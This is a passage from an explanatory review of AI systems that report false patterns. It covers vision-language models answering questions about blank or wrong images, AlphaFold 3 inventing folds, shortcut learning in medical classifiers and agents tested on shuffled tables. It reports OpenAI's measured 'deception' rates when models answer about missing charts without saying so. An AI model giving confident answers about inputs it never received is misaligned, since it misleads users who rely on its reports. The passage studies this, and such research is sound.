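Further training on correct images alone made the model answer almost every question, presumably because every training example rewarded an answer. Adding blank images to the training data corrected this only when the image was blank.

The row with unanswerable questions shows the effect of generic refusal training. The model learned to decline questions that had no answer, but these questions always came with a valid image. It still produced mirages for 77.3% of invalid images, more than the original model. The training examples had taught it to decline based on the question alone.

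In the full set, the same question has an answer for some images and a refusal for others, so the model has to use the image to get both right. Whisper's training on silence alone lacked this contrast.

The benefit also extended beyond the training data. When the researchers left one subject area out of training at a time, the mirage rate in that area averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when they trained on all ten. They also tested on MMStar, an outside benchmark, using a different method to build the wrong images. There the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy barely changed.

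### Where the theory and the method part ways

Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem about a training objective that rules out models that ignore the image. It uses the "evidence advantage" of an image, which is how much the image raises the log-probability of an answer compared with a blank:

log P(answer | question, image) − log P(answer | question, blank).

The objective rewards the model for giving the right image a larger advantage than several wrong ones. A model that ignores images gives them all the same advantage, so it can't be optimal if the images carry any information about the answers.

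However, they used a different objective for the results above. Its first stage compares the projector's output for each image with a representation of the question, without using the answer, and the theorem doesn't cover that. When they trained on the evidence advantage in an earlier experiment with Qwen, the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. (These rates are higher than those above because a stricter grader counted answers about the wrong image as mirages.) The blank term is the same for every image in the comparison, so it cancels out, and the model again learns nothing about how to respond to a blank.

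The first stage alone didn't help either, raising Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the earlier experiment, training on refusals alone gave a rate of 9.7%, compared with 9.4% for both stages together. For Qwen at least, the examples with refusals accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This supports the claim that ordinary training doesn't determine how a model responds to blank and wrong images, but gives little support to the theorem. The researchers did not test refusals alone on the full range of models.

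### Evidence from inside the models

If a model can answer without an image, it may also fail to use an image it is given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead replied that it couldn't answer.

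The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activity while it processes the image and its answer. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired rewordings of the same question that had led to different labels. On radiology questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time, respectively. On some other benchmarks, the gap between the probes and the text-only classifier was only one to three percentage points.

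Another set of probes used the difference between the activity with and without the image, and reached 97% and 96% on the radiology questions. These results are less impressive than they look because the labels depend on whether the model objected when the image was missing, and the activity without the image includes the model processing that objection.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another in which it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose short wording gives few clues to the answer. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not test whether changing the internal activity changed the answers. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that examined the image properly might reach the same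 answer it would have guessed.

### A failure of perception or of candour?

AI companies tend to treat answers about missing images as a problem of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, includes prompts with missing attachments. OpenAI uses questions about missing charts to measure "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI removed content from some of GPT-5's training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. GPT-5's deception rate on the chart questions was 9%, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

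The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for GPT-5.2 when the prompt allowed a flexible answer. When the prompt required a strict format, such as only an integer, GPT-5.1 stayed at 34% but GPT-5.2 rose to 89%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritised following the format over abstaining. Calling an integer-only answer deceptive seems harsh, since the format leaves no room for an objection, but this doesn't excuse the 54% rate with flexible prompts or an invented licence plate in an open-ended answer.

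Failures of perception don't seem to cause mirages on blank images. Ahmed and colleagues eliminated these mirages in Qwen by training only small additions to the language model, without changing the vision encoder, so the language model must already have been receiving the information that the image was blank. Ben-Levi and colleagues likewise found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or projector.

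Some models can also recognise an unsuitable image when asked. Miah and colleagues told models to answer each question and to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified 88.7% of inputs correctly, while weaker models called most of them related. When the stronger models fail, then, it is often because they don't check for the problem or don't mention it unless the prompt raises it. Their answers mislead the user, but this isn't evidence of an intention to deceive, because a model may answer without working out whether the image is suitable.

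Recognizing a problem with an image depends more on perception when the image is damaged, or wrong but similar, than when it is blank. After the training with refusals, Qwen still gave mirages for 24.4% of wrong images of the same kind, compared with 0.4% of blanks. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tests MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on images with increasing amounts of noise or blur. The paper identifies a breaking point for each type of damage and, among images the model had originally classified correctly, counts how often it still answers at that point instead of abstaining. For photographs of the retina, it still answered 64.8% of the time with noise and 16.0% with blur. For skin lesions, it answered every time with either. Whether MedGemma abstains therefore depends on both the type of damage and the type of image.

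## A protein model that folds disordered regions

AlphaFold 3 is a neural network that predicts the shape of a protein by giving a position for every atom. It does this even for parts of the protein that have no fixed shape, and sometimes it places their atoms in a compact fold that doesn't exist.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues. Many chains fold into one stable shape, but others keep changing shape, along their whole length or in long stretches. Biologists call these proteins and regions intrinsically disordered. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Hitting undruggable disease targets* (2025), they make up nearly half of all human protein and drive important signals inside cells. A model that predicts a compact fold for such a region is reporting a false pattern. Refuting that fold takes a laboratory experiment because the amino acid sequence doesn't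 show the protein's shape, whereas anyone can refute a false rule about five numbers by checking the numbers.

### From random coordinates to a structure

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024. One part of the network summarises how the pieces of the molecule relate to each other, and a second part, the diffusion module, produces the coordinates (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*).

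The diffusion module was trained on known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with random noise added to the positions of the atoms. It learned to predict the true positions, which mainly requires knowledge of local chemistry, such as bond geometry, when there is little noise, and knowledge of the overall shape when there is a lot. To make a prediction, the module starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step.

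A simple case shows why the result looks definite even when the network is uncertain. Suppose an atom on a line is equally likely to be at −1 or +1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the noisy position is x, the best guess for the true position is

tanh(x/σ²).

At x = 0.5, this gives 0.06 when σ is 3 and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. The diffusion module's guess starts near the middle and moves to one of the two real positions as the noise falls. A different random start may lead to the other position. In contrast, a network that had to give a single answer with the lowest squared error would output 0, where the atom never is.

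A perfect diffusion model would give a disordered region a different loose shape on each run. But AlphaFold 3 was trained on an archive of experimentally measured structures, which often have gaps where a region moved too much to measure. Abramson and colleagues show a nuclear pore complex, a large assembly of proteins, in which 1,854 residues have no measured position. Training can't compare predictions in these gaps with measured positions, so the model presumably fills them with shapes like those it learned elsewhere.

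### Adding predicted loops to the training data

Abramson and colleagues say the biggest problem with the diffusion approach is that it produces invented structure. They addressed this by changing the training data, as was done for Whisper and the vision-language models. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier version without diffusion, which usually represents unstructured regions as long, extended loops.

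Biologists recognise extended, ribbon-like loops as a sign that the model found no structure. The loops don't show a disordered region's true shape, since the region has no single shape. AlphaFold 3 learned to produce these loops from another network's output, without any measurements of how disordered regions move.

The researchers also changed how the software chooses among the candidate structures from different random starts. They added a term that favours structures with more surface exposed to water, because an extended chain exposes more than a compact fold does.

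Abramson and colleagues report that adding predictions to the training data greatly reduced the structure AlphaFold 3 invented in disordered regions. They tested how well the model identifies disorder in 151 proteins (46,093 residues) from a community benchmark, all with little similarity to the training data. They also show one disordered protein as predicted with and without the extra training data. The problem didn't disappear, and they list it among the model's limitations.

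### What the confidence score measures

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how accurate its own structure is. Its main score, pLDDT, estimates LDDT, which compares a prediction with a measured structure. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025) explains that LDDT considers pairs of atoms up to 15 ångströms apart in the measured structure (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). It checks whether the prediction reproduces each distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four success rates. If two atoms are 10 ångströms apart and the prediction puts them 11.5 apart, the pair passes two of the four tests and contributes 50 out of 100.

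Users generally treat a pLDDT above 70 as confident and one below 50 as a sign of disorder. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (2025), a disorder-prediction benchmark, converted low AlphaFold 3 scores directly into predictions of disorder.

Abramson and colleagues state that invented regions typically have very low confidence. The European Bioinformatics Institute's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* puts their scores usually well below 50 and describes invented structure as quite rare. It also warns that AlphaFold 3 may draw a helix where AlphaFold 2 would have drawn a ribbon. Because the helix looks normal, users must rely mainly on the score to recognize that it may be invented.

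### Checks against known disordered regions

In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with DisProt, a database of disordered regions that curators compile from experiments. They chose 72 proteins that were more than 75% disordered and made 15 predictions for each. They counted residues with a pLDDT above 70 as ordered and those below 70 as disordered.

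The predictions disagreed with DisProt for 32% of residues. Gopalan and Narayanan classify 22% of residues as hallucinations and attribute the other 10% to context, because DisProt records that those residues can change from disordered to ordered.

The 22% combines disordered residues that AlphaFold 3 scored as ordered with ordered residues that it scored as disordered, so it isn't a rate of invented folds. The first group may include regions that fold under certain conditions, since 45 of the 72 proteins had no record of whether they could. Some of the second group may be disordered residues that the database doesn't record as disordered, since *DisProt in 2024* notes that most biophysical studies examine one region rather than a whole protein.

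The study also defines order by the confidence score, so a compact fold with a score of 40 counts as a correct prediction of disorder. It therefore can't show how often invented folds get low scores. It does allow a rough estimate of how many disordered residues score above 70. Between 10% and 32% of all residues were disordered in DisProt but had scores that high. Since at least 75% of all residues were disordered, the share among disordered residues was between 10% and 43%. The proteins were an unusual sample, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

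In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) studied 273 proteins from DisProt that had no measured structure and counted how many of the disordered residues AlphaFold 2 had placed in helices or other regular structures. In some groups of proteins with unusually uniform packing, the share reached 80%, mostly in long helices. AlphaFold 2 doesn't use diffusion, so diffusion can't be the only cause of invented structure.

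Sarti and Cazals also built a plausibility score from how crowded each residue's surroundings are. In 15.8% of 23,393 predicted human structures, at least a tenth of the residues were rated both confident (a pLDDT of 70 or more) and implausible. In 2.1%, at least half were. Most of the affected residues were in long, bent helices. Each short piece of such a helix has ordinary geometry, which may be why pLDDT, a score based on local distances, misses the problem. But these figures measure disagreement between two scores, and the researchers had no reliable labels for testing the new one.

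### Random amino-acid sequences

Random sequences are another test, since most of them shouldn't fold into a stable shape. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, ran 644 random sequences through AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which relies on a language model trained on protein sequences. They also tested 763 spurious sequences, which are in databases only because software mistook other DNA for genes, and 644 real proteins that were not mainly disordered. The table gives the average pLDDT.

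| Model | Real proteins | Spurious, all lengths | Spurious, up to 50 residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 89.3 | 65.2 | 80.7 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 85.5 | 57.4 | 71.2 |
| ESMFold | 72.2 | 39.8 | 56.3 |

AlphaFold 3 gave the short spurious sequences an average score well inside the range that users treat as confident. Short random sequences also scored highly, although both versions of AlphaFold scored random sequences lower than spurious ones. Orr and Bateman suggest that random sequences scored lower because they have fewer matches in the databases AlphaFold searches. The scores clearly separated real proteins from spurious ones only above 100 residues.

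A short sequence can score highly without having a compact fold. Many of the confident predictions were single helices, and a short chain can form few other shapes. Only one family labeled spurious had a convincing compact fold, and that prediction was probably correct. The family's gene repeatedly appears beside the genes for a known bacterial toxin and its antitoxin, which suggests that the family is a real protein and was mislabeled.

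A second score, pTM, estimates the accuracy of the overall shape from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 counting as confident. AlphaFold 3's pTM averaged only 0.35 for the short spurious sequences, so the score helps somewhat in detecting them. It helps less below 30 residues, where real proteins also score very low. Orr and Bateman trained a classifier on length and both AlphaFold 3 scores, then tested it on a collection with 2% spurious sequences. At a threshold that rejected no real protein, the classifier caught 27% of the spurious sequences. Over repeated samples, it caught 47% on average.

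*Zinc-Induced Folding and Solution Structure of the Eponymous Novel Zinc Finger* (2025) combines tests on random sequences with laboratory measurements. A zinc finger is a small piece of protein that folds around a zinc ion, which it holds with the amino acids cysteine and histidine. The researchers generated 25 random sequences with the same length (27 residues) and the same numbers of cysteines and histidines as a real zinc finger. AlphaFold 3 gave 22 a pLDDT above 70, and four of these scored above 90. In 13 of the 25 predicted structures, exactly four cysteines or histidines surrounded the zinc, as in a typical real site.

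The random sequences scored about as high as the real zinc finger, so the scores couldn't distinguish them from it. The researchers suggest that the diffusion process may have produced false structures, or that short sequences may be more likely to resemble some fragment in the training data, even if the fragment would not fold by itself. Nobody made the random sequences in a laboratory, and some might really bind zinc.

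The team made two fragments of the real protein. The 20-residue fragment bound zinc tightly but did not settle into a stable fold, yet AlphaFold 3 confidently predicted a structure for it. The 27-residue fragment did fold. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted which four cysteines hold the zinc, but it missed a short helix, and its model differed from the measured structure by about 4 ångströms. Researchers usually consider a prediction accurate if the difference is below about 2.5 ångströms.

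AlphaFold 3's confidence score was a better warning than AlphaFold 2's on another kind of artificial sequence. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* (2025) tests random sequences repeated many times over. AlphaFold 2 often folded them into a β-solenoid, a coil of stacked turns, and gave these structures high confidence scores despite their unrealistic features. AlphaFold 3 predicted even more of these coils but gave them lower scores. The sequences do have some structure because they repeat, and a coil of identical turns reflects that repetition.

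### Regions that fold with a partner

Some disordered regions fold when they bind another molecule, so a predicted fold may be correct for the bound form. *DisProt in 2024* gives three examples of proteins that are disordered alone but that AlphaFold 2 folds with high confidence. The antitoxin YefM folds when it binds another protein, and calsequestrin-1 folds when it binds calcium. The third, which helps to control protein production, folds when the cell attaches a phosphate group to it. AlphaFold 2 may have learned the folded forms from similar proteins measured while bound to their partners, or its training may have favoured folded structures in general.

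Evolutionary evidence offers a clue to which predicted folds are real. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) cites evidence that disordered regions with confident predictions have more known relatives, and better-conserved sequences, than those with low scores. We would expect this if cells depended on the fold. But it doesn't prove the folds are real, because AlphaFold uses related sequences as input, and having more of them may itself raise its confidence.

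AlphaFold 3's predictions can also stay the same whether or not a binding partner is present. Gopalan and Narayanan modelled 17 proteins both alone and with molecules they normally bind, and 89% of residues kept the same classification. Cereblon is a clearer example. The protein is open when alone and closed when it binds certain drugs, but Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. A fold predicted for a protein alone may therefore be accurate only for its bound form.

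### Wrong conclusions from a confident fold

A biologist who takes calsequestrin-1's predicted fold as its permanent shape would miss that the protein needs calcium to fold. If a predicted fold never occurs, a chemist might design a drug for a pocket that doesn't exist, and a geneticist might wrongly attribute a mutation's harm to structural damage. With the random zinc fingers, someone who trusted the predicted site would conclude that a protein binds zinc when the only evidence is its composition. These mistakes could affect important parts of a protein, since 18% of the residues that DisProt links to a biological process in Gopalan and Narayanan's sample were among those they called hallucinations.

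Running AlphaFold 3 again is unlikely to reveal the error. Gopalan and Narayanan found that its confidence varied little between random starts. Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues (2026) report in *Experiment-guided AlphaFold3 resolves measurement-consistent protein ensembles* that the model tends to settle on one dominant shape even when the real protein has several. Image classifiers trained separately on the same random labels disagreed about new pictures, which exposed the memorisation. Repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 use the same weights, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a fold is real than agreement between separately trained models would be.

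## Medical image classifiers that learn the wrong feature

High accuracy on new scans can also be weak evidence that a classifier has learned to detect disease if the scans come from the same source as the training data. Suppose two hospitals supply 500 scans each, and each hospital prints its own marker in the corner. At hospital A, 90% of the scans are from ill patients, and at hospital B, 10% are. A classifier that uses only the marker, labeling every scan from A "ill" and every scan from B "healthy", correctly labels 450 scans from each hospital, or 90%. It will also score about 90% on new scans from A and B. At a third hospital, where half of the patients are ill and the marker was not in the training data, it gives every scan the same label and scores 50%.

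Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" for this failure. The networks that memorised random labels did no better than guessing on held-out pictures, so ordinary testing was enough to reveal the problem. A classifier that relies on the hospital marker still does well on such a test, because the marker really is correlated with the disease in every new batch from hospitals A and B.

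Medical studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The marker classifier has an AUC of 0.90 on the pooled scans but exactly 0.5 within either hospital, because all patients at the same hospital get the same score. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital can reveal this shortcut without data from a third hospital.

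*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images from both systems, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each system, and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images.

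### COVID-19 classifiers and their data sources

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, mention a team that reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images and 50 healthy ones. The healthy images came from a collection of children's X-rays, so the classifier might have reached nearly that accuracy just by telling adults from children.

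Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with the lungs hidden. They scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square 300 pixels wide. A network trained on the remaining border could still tell any two of four collections apart, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.999.

Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the others, still with the lungs hidden, and took the negative test images from a collection left out of training. A fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5, since almost nothing about the disease remained visible. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and 0.36 or 0.42 for the children's X-rays, depending on how they divided the COVID-19 images. The networks labelled nearly everything as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 collection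 had no distinctive look because doctors all over the world had contributed to it. The networks would then have learned to recognise the negative collections they were trained on and put everything else in the COVID-19 class.

The hidden-lung experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but a classifier given images that include the lungs might not use it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset imitated those of earlier studies and drew on 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. In their second dataset, the positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain.

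Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. (This presumably means half of the margin over guessing, since half of even a perfect AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.) Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other dataset, so collecting the positive and negative images in one region had not solved the problem. The gap also appeared with simpler networks, and when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The radiologist test makes it unlikely that infections that don't show on an X-ray caused the gap.

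DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, enough to move a prediction from 1% to 99.99%. For the positive image, it lowered them by 5.63, enough to move a prediction from 99% to 26%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the prediction.

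Testing at another hospital catches only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals, not how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

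### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an arthritis study to train a network to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which an X-ray shouldn't reveal. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

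These predictions are far from reliable, but the researchers rule out chance. They write that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer" (quoted in Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). One likely explanation is that the models recognise which clinic took the X-ray. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of the same X-rays, predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between clinics. If people near one clinic eat more beans, recognising the clinic helps to predict who eats them.

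The clinic can't be the whole explanation, because removing differences between sites and X-ray machines helped only a little. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that when the researchers blocked one shortcut, the network learned another that it had not used before. It could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Sex, age and weight probably affect how a knee looks too, and all three may be related to drinking beer. A prediction based on them might work at any hospital, but it would not show that beer leaves a trace in the knee.

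### Why training favours the easy feature

Networks prefer simple rules, and the way training adjusts their weights helps to explain which feature they learn first. Take a classifier with two inputs and a weight for each. The marker is +1 or −1 and matches the diagnosis in 90% of scans. The sign of disease always matches the diagnosis, but it is faint, so its input is only +0.1 or −0.1. With the usual training objective, the push on each weight is the average over all scans of

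input × diagnosis × (probability given to the wrong answer),

where the diagnosis is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. Both weights start at zero, so every probability is 0.5. The push is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the marker and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the sign of disease, so the marker's weight grows eight times as fast.

When the marker's weight has grown enough to make the classifier 90% confident in its answers, the probability given to the wrong answer is 0.1 for the 90% of scans where the marker is right and 0.9 for the other 10%, an average of 0.18. The push on the sign of disease has then fallen to 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, about a third of its original size. Because the push isn't zero, this simple classifier would come to rely on the sign of disease with enough training, but a deep network could instead memorise the scans where the marker is wrong.

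If the marker matches the diagnosis in every scan, the training updates that would teach the network to use the sign of disease shrink towards zero. The early COVID-19 datasets came close to this, because every positive image came from a different source than the negative ones.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added a small square to chest X-rays as a shortcut for a network learning to detect a collapsed lung. They varied how often the square went with the diagnosis in training, then compared the share of ill patients the network detected when the square matched the training pattern and when it contradicted it. The gap was 39 percentage points when the square went with the diagnosis 75% of the time, 91 points at 95%, and 100 points when it always did, meaning the network detected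 every ill patient in one group and none in the other.

### Shortcuts that carry medical information

Some of these features do help with diagnosis. At hospital A in the opening example, the odds of disease are 9 to 1 before anyone examines the scan. If a shadow on the lung is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, a patient with the shadow has odds of 27 to 1 at hospital A, a 96% probability of disease. At hospital B, where the odds start at 1 to 9, the shadow raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. Both figures are correct, so a classifier that ignored the marker would do worse at these two hospitals. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that ordinary training produces this difference between hospitals because it matches a classifier's probabilities to how common the disease is in each group of training images.

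DeGrave makes a similar concession about age in a 2021 interview with the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. A classifier might estimate from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and so more likely to have COVID-19. He calls this "not wrong per se", but a doctor expects the result to be based on signs of disease in the image.

The doctor may then count the same fact twice. Suppose that being elderly triples a patient's odds of disease from 1:9 (10%) to 1:3 (25%). If the classifier also triples the odds because of age, and the doctor takes this as new evidence from the lungs, the doctor's estimate rises to 1:1 (50%).

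A classifier can learn to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat it. The drain is good evidence of the condition, but a patient who has one has usually been diagnosed already. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The lower figure is more relevant to patients who still need a diagnosis. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on what the user wants to learn from the classifier, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that people often have to make that judgement.

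### Detecting shortcuts

Researchers can look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to a single property, such as contrast or sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method can only find shortcuts that involve the properties researchers choose to test.

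*RoentMod* tests a trained classifier by using a generative model to add one disease to a real X-ray, then checking whether the classifier's predictions for other diseases also rise. A rise suggests that the classifier relies on a feature of the wrong disease, although the generator could also cause it by adding more than the intended change.

Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 simple classifiers at different depths of the image network in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, and measured how confident each classifier was. Boland and colleagues had found that networks became overconfident in early layers if the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image, and in later layers if it was a small square. For collapsed lungs, MedCLIP's confidence rose in the later layers, which fits a localised shortcut such as a drain. But the rise was large for patients with collapsed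 lungs whether or not they had drains, and the AUC differed by only 0.028 between the two groups, so the evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains is weak.

The labels were also unreliable. The researchers inspected five images of patients without a collapsed lung and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Another dataset contained an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

### Repairs and their limits

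Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several repairs on the same task, detecting fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, and also tested the networks on images where this relation was reversed.

| Training method | AUC, original test images | AUC, relation reversed |
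|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Repeat the rare combinations (rebalancing) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Penalise internal activity that reveals sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Separate disease from sex, using distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Separate disease from sex, using mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing worked about as well as the best of the more complicated methods, but it needs examples that break the pattern, and the early COVID-19 datasets had none to repeat. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative images.

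Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, without the added shortcut, then trained a second network on the rest while penalising it for departing from the teacher's predictions at each layer. When the square went with the diagnosis 95% of the time, this cut the gap in detection rates from 91 to 9 percentage points. Two established methods, which give extra weight to groups or images that a network misclassifies, left gaps of 98 and 95 points, although the researchers had not tuned them for these data. The teacher method was less effective against noise, reducing the gap only from 94 to 37 points, compared with a gap of 13 points for a network trained on clean images.

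The researchers had added the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which images were clean. A hospital would first have to identify its own shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (2026) warns that editing shortcuts such as tubes or implants out of images can alter the medical content or leave new artefacts.

Kina and Petersen's classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.995 when the ill patients had drains and the healthy ones didn't. When this was reversed, the AUC was 0.23, so the classifier ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an ill patient without one 77% of the time. Kina and Petersen corrected the scores without retraining the network. They adjusted them separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In the opening example, this would change both the 96% and the 25% to 75%, the probability of disease given the shadow alone if half of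 patients are ill.

After the correction, the AUC was 0.73 both for patients whose drains matched the diagnosis and for those whose drains didn't. The network must therefore have learned something about the disease, even though the drain had dominated its scores. But the test set had only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. It also overshot with MedSigLIP, a large pre-trained model, where the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 for mismatched cases but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for matching ones.

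## Data-analysis agents run on shuffled data

An agent is a language model that runs code and takes several steps by itself to finish a task. Given a table and a question, agents such as OpenAI's Codex can clean the data, choose and run a statistical test, and write a report. The COVID-19 classifiers learned relations that were real in the collected images, but a table with shuffled columns contains no such relations, so any effect an agent reports in it is a false positive.

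*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's answers on real tables with its answers on shuffled copies. The study used GPT-5.2-Codex and eleven datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes") and explained its answer. The prompt told it to consider statistical significance and to answer "no" if there was no evidence of a relationship. The original number-series prompt, by contrast, presupposed a pattern.

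The agent analysed each real table 100 times and its shuffled version 100 times. The researchers shuffled every column separately, which also removed the links between the predictors. They divided the runs equally among five variants that shouldn't change a competent analysis: irrelevant extra columns, generic column names, swapped column names, an opening statement that the answer was probably "yes", and one that it was probably "no". The variant explained less than 6% of the variation in scores for every dataset, so most of the variation was between repeated runs of the same task.

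### The yes check and the overlap check

The yes check tests whether the agent's mean answer on the real table is above 50. The researchers drew 100 answers at random from the 100 real ones, allowing repeats, and calculated their mean. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these means that were 50 or lower. The dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

The overlap check measures how similar the answers on real and shuffled data are. The researchers smoothed each set of answers into a density curve and calculated the area under the lower of the two curves:

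overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 100.

Suppose the agent answers 20 in 70% of shuffled runs and 60 in the rest, while on the real table it answers 60 half the time and 80 half the time. Without smoothing, the overlap is 0.3, because the only shared answer is 60, which makes up 30% of the shuffled answers and 50% of the real ones, and the smaller share counts. This dataset would pass the yes check, with a mean of 70 on the real table, but fail the overlap check, because 0.3 is above the researchers' limit of 0.2.

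| Question | Mean, shuffled | Mean, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students rate good-looking teachers higher? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do referees give more red cards to dark-skinned footballers? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
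| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkey group wins a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do feminine hurricane names lead to fewer precautions? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
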